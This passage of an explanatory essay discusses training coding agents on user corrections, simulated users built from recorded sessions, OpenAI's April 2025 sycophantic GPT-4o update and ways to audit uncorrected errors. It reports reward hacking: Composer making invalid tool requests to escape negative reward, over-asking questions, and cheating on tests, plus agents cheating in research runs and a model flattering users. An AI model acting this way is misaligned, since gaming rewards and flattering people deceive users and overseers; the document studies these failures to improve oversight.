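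In *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026), a monitor for coding agents learns from annotated examples whether to let the agent continue, redirect it, or pause it and ask the user for something. An explicit "continue" label is better evidence than silence, provided someone examined the step before labeling it.

### What Composer learned from its users

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on real users. After the training, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These are modest signs of improvement, but an edit can also stay because nobody noticed its errors.

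While training Composer, Cursor initially discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid request to use a tool. Composer learned to make such requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

Later, the agent learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through its monitoring that the agent was editing less and changed the reward. Training encouraged too many questions here but discouraged a useful one in the expense-report example, so what an agent learns depends on exactly which reactions count toward the reward.

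Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with when working with real users than in a simulated environment, because real users are trying to get something done. This is convincing for failures that users can see, such as a broken tool call that stops their work. It is less convincing for an error in the accounting basis, which doesn't interrupt them.

Of these cases, Cursor's comes closest to showing how the effort of correcting an agent affects its later behaviour, but Cursor didn't vary that effort. None of the studies discussed here has measured the whole effect, from effort to later behaviour. A company could measure it by running the randomised trial of a one-key control suggested for session logs, training a separate copy of the agent on each group's data, and testing both copies on tasks where the researchers know how to recognise shallow and deep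 errors.

### Simulated users built from recorded sessions

Developers can also use recorded corrections to build simulated users for testing or training new agents. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) builds them from 89 recorded programming sessions. For each session, a language model infers what the user wanted, what they would accept, and what led them to make each request. The simulated user then responds to a different agent doing the same work.

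Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes users accepted everything they didn't object to. The simulated user also ignores any problem the recording gives no evidence of. If the finance assistant never noticed the wrong accounting basis, the simulated assistant won't object to it either, however many agents it tests.

A simulated user is more attentive than a real person in that it reads every action the agent takes and every result. It may also be more persistent. In a study where 16 people reviewed simulations of themselves, three found that the simulated user kept insisting on something they would have let go. Participants marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them.

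The scoring can also favour agents whose errors go unmentioned. Kim and colleagues multiply the share of goals an agent meets by

$$\frac{\text{messages from the real user}+1}{\text{messages from the simulated user}+1}$$

where neither count includes the opening request. If the real user sent three messages, an agent that meets every goal after three messages scores 100%. One that meets only 60% of the goals after a single message scores 120%. The goals come from the recorded session as well, so an error that the original user missed may not count against either agent.

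An earlier simulator, SWE-Together, mostly reuses the real user's messages. In Kim and colleagues' tests, 96% of its replays contained at least one turn where the real user had stepped in but the simulator let the agent continue. The figure for SWE-WhatIf was about 6%, but 52% of its replays included a request for extra work that the real user never made. *SWE-Touch* (2026) simulates users who edit the code themselves while the agent works. These edits are designed to conflict with the task and, according to the paper, don't represent everything real users do.

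Simulated users do less harm in training if the reward doesn't depend on their approval. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoInteract, whose simulated users are based on how programmers talk to agents in the SWE-chat logs, including how often they push back. But the agent's reward comes from running tests on its final code. On two sets of programming problems, this training raised a small model's average score from 29.9 to 43.0.

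The tests also helped to select good training tasks. When a language model judged the answers instead, the average across three benchmarks fell from 34.0 to 25.0. Replacing the realistic users with a generic one lowered the average only to 32.0. The simulated users in AutoInteract can see the correct solution, so they can catch mistakes that real users might miss, but the agent gets little practice with people who miss its mistakes.

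### Thumbs up and the April 2025 update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among several other changes. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that together the changes probably weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers, so the new reward likely amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called training on thumbs-up data risky.

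Tests with a small number of users, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, had looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it. A test that uses much the same signal as the training will tend to miss the same problems.

The episode is good evidence that one-click feedback can contribute to a bad update, but weaker evidence about agents. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so nobody knows how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The trouble also came partly from people approving of answers that pleased them, whereas the main concern with agents is errors that draw no reaction. Developers can also test a programming agent's work, which is harder to do with a conversation about someone's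 feelings. The lesson that best applies to agents is to evaluate them with something other than the reactions used to train them.

### Finding the errors nobody corrected

The most direct remedy is to audit a random sample of the work that nobody corrected. In the example with the 1-minute control, 180 of the 800 approved reports contain a deep error. If an auditor takes half an hour per report and finds 80% of the deep errors, finding 50 of them takes about 278 audits, or 139 hours. If only one approved report in 100 had a deep error, finding 50 would take 6,250 audits and more than 3,000 hours.

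AI auditors would be cheaper but also miss things. Li, Jin and colleagues gave eight models the logs of 169 machine-learning research runs in which an agent had cheated to raise its score, and asked which commands were responsible. Typically, it was one command among hundreds. The best model, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of the offending commands on average, and 70% of the commands it flagged were in fact responsible. Most of the cheating was artificial, and because every log contained some, the test doesn't measure how many false alarms there would be in honest work.

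Developers can also ask users about steps they didn't correct. A general question such as "Is anything wrong?" would hardly help the finance assistant, who sees nothing wrong. A specific question might help, such as whether an expense counts when the company incurs it or when the company pays it, but the developer has to know which question to ask.

*Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) collects structured critiques of websites built by a model, including the evidence for each problem and its severity. An agent revises the site, and the revised work becomes training data. This method doesn't depend on a user deciding to complain, though someone still has to produce the critiques.

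The best evidence on which of an agent's steps to question comes from an experiment without human users. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) took 1,864 agent runs and tried four kinds of AI-written correction at every step except the last, letting the agent finish each time. This produced about 82,000 outcomes, including many for steps that nobody would normally correct.

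An agent's uncertainty was a poor guide to where a correction would help. On one of the three benchmarks, even the best measure of uncertainty had a median rank correlation of only 0.15 with the benefit of a correction. Correcting a random step in a successful run lowered the average score by up to 14 percentage points for one agent and 32 for the other, so asking about every step would be a mistake if the agent acted on every answer. A monitor that learned from the measured outcomes, and limited how often it disturbed successful runs, improved results by an average of 7.8 points. The method needs tasks that software can restart and score automatically, which rules out most office work.

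Developers could instead give more weight to corrections of errors that people rarely notice. In the example, dividing the 180 shallow corrections by 0.9 and the 20 deep ones by 0.1 gives the right total of 200 for each. But chance would typically move the estimate for deep errors by about 42, compared with 5 for shallow ones. If people noticed only 5% of the deep errors and the developer assumed 10%, the estimate would be half the true number. Weighting can't account for errors that nobody notices, because they produce no corrections to weight.

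The same reasoning applies to silence. If half of all reports had a shallow error and people corrected 90% of these, silence would lower the chance of an error from 50% to 9%. If deep errors were equally common but people corrected only 10% of them, silence would lower the chance only to 47%. The developer could therefore treat silence as strong evidence that the date formats are right, but as almost no evidence that the accounting is. None of these studies tested such weights on real corrections, and estimating how often people notice each kind of error would probably require an audit anyway.

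Delayed outcomes, such as later bug fixes, involve less guesswork. In a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback in its sycophantic update.

Automatic tests measure the outcome more quickly, but agents can learn to exploit them. *Composer 2.5* reports unexpected cheating after Cursor trained the agent on many artificial tasks, some of which required it to rebuild a deleted feature and pass the tests.

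Waiting for later corrections also conflicts with rapid training. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release more than 30 versions in a week, before many bugs had been fixed. Jackson and colleagues prefer to train each version on its own recent behaviour, because older data increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. An accounting error found in next year's audit would come from a version replaced long before.
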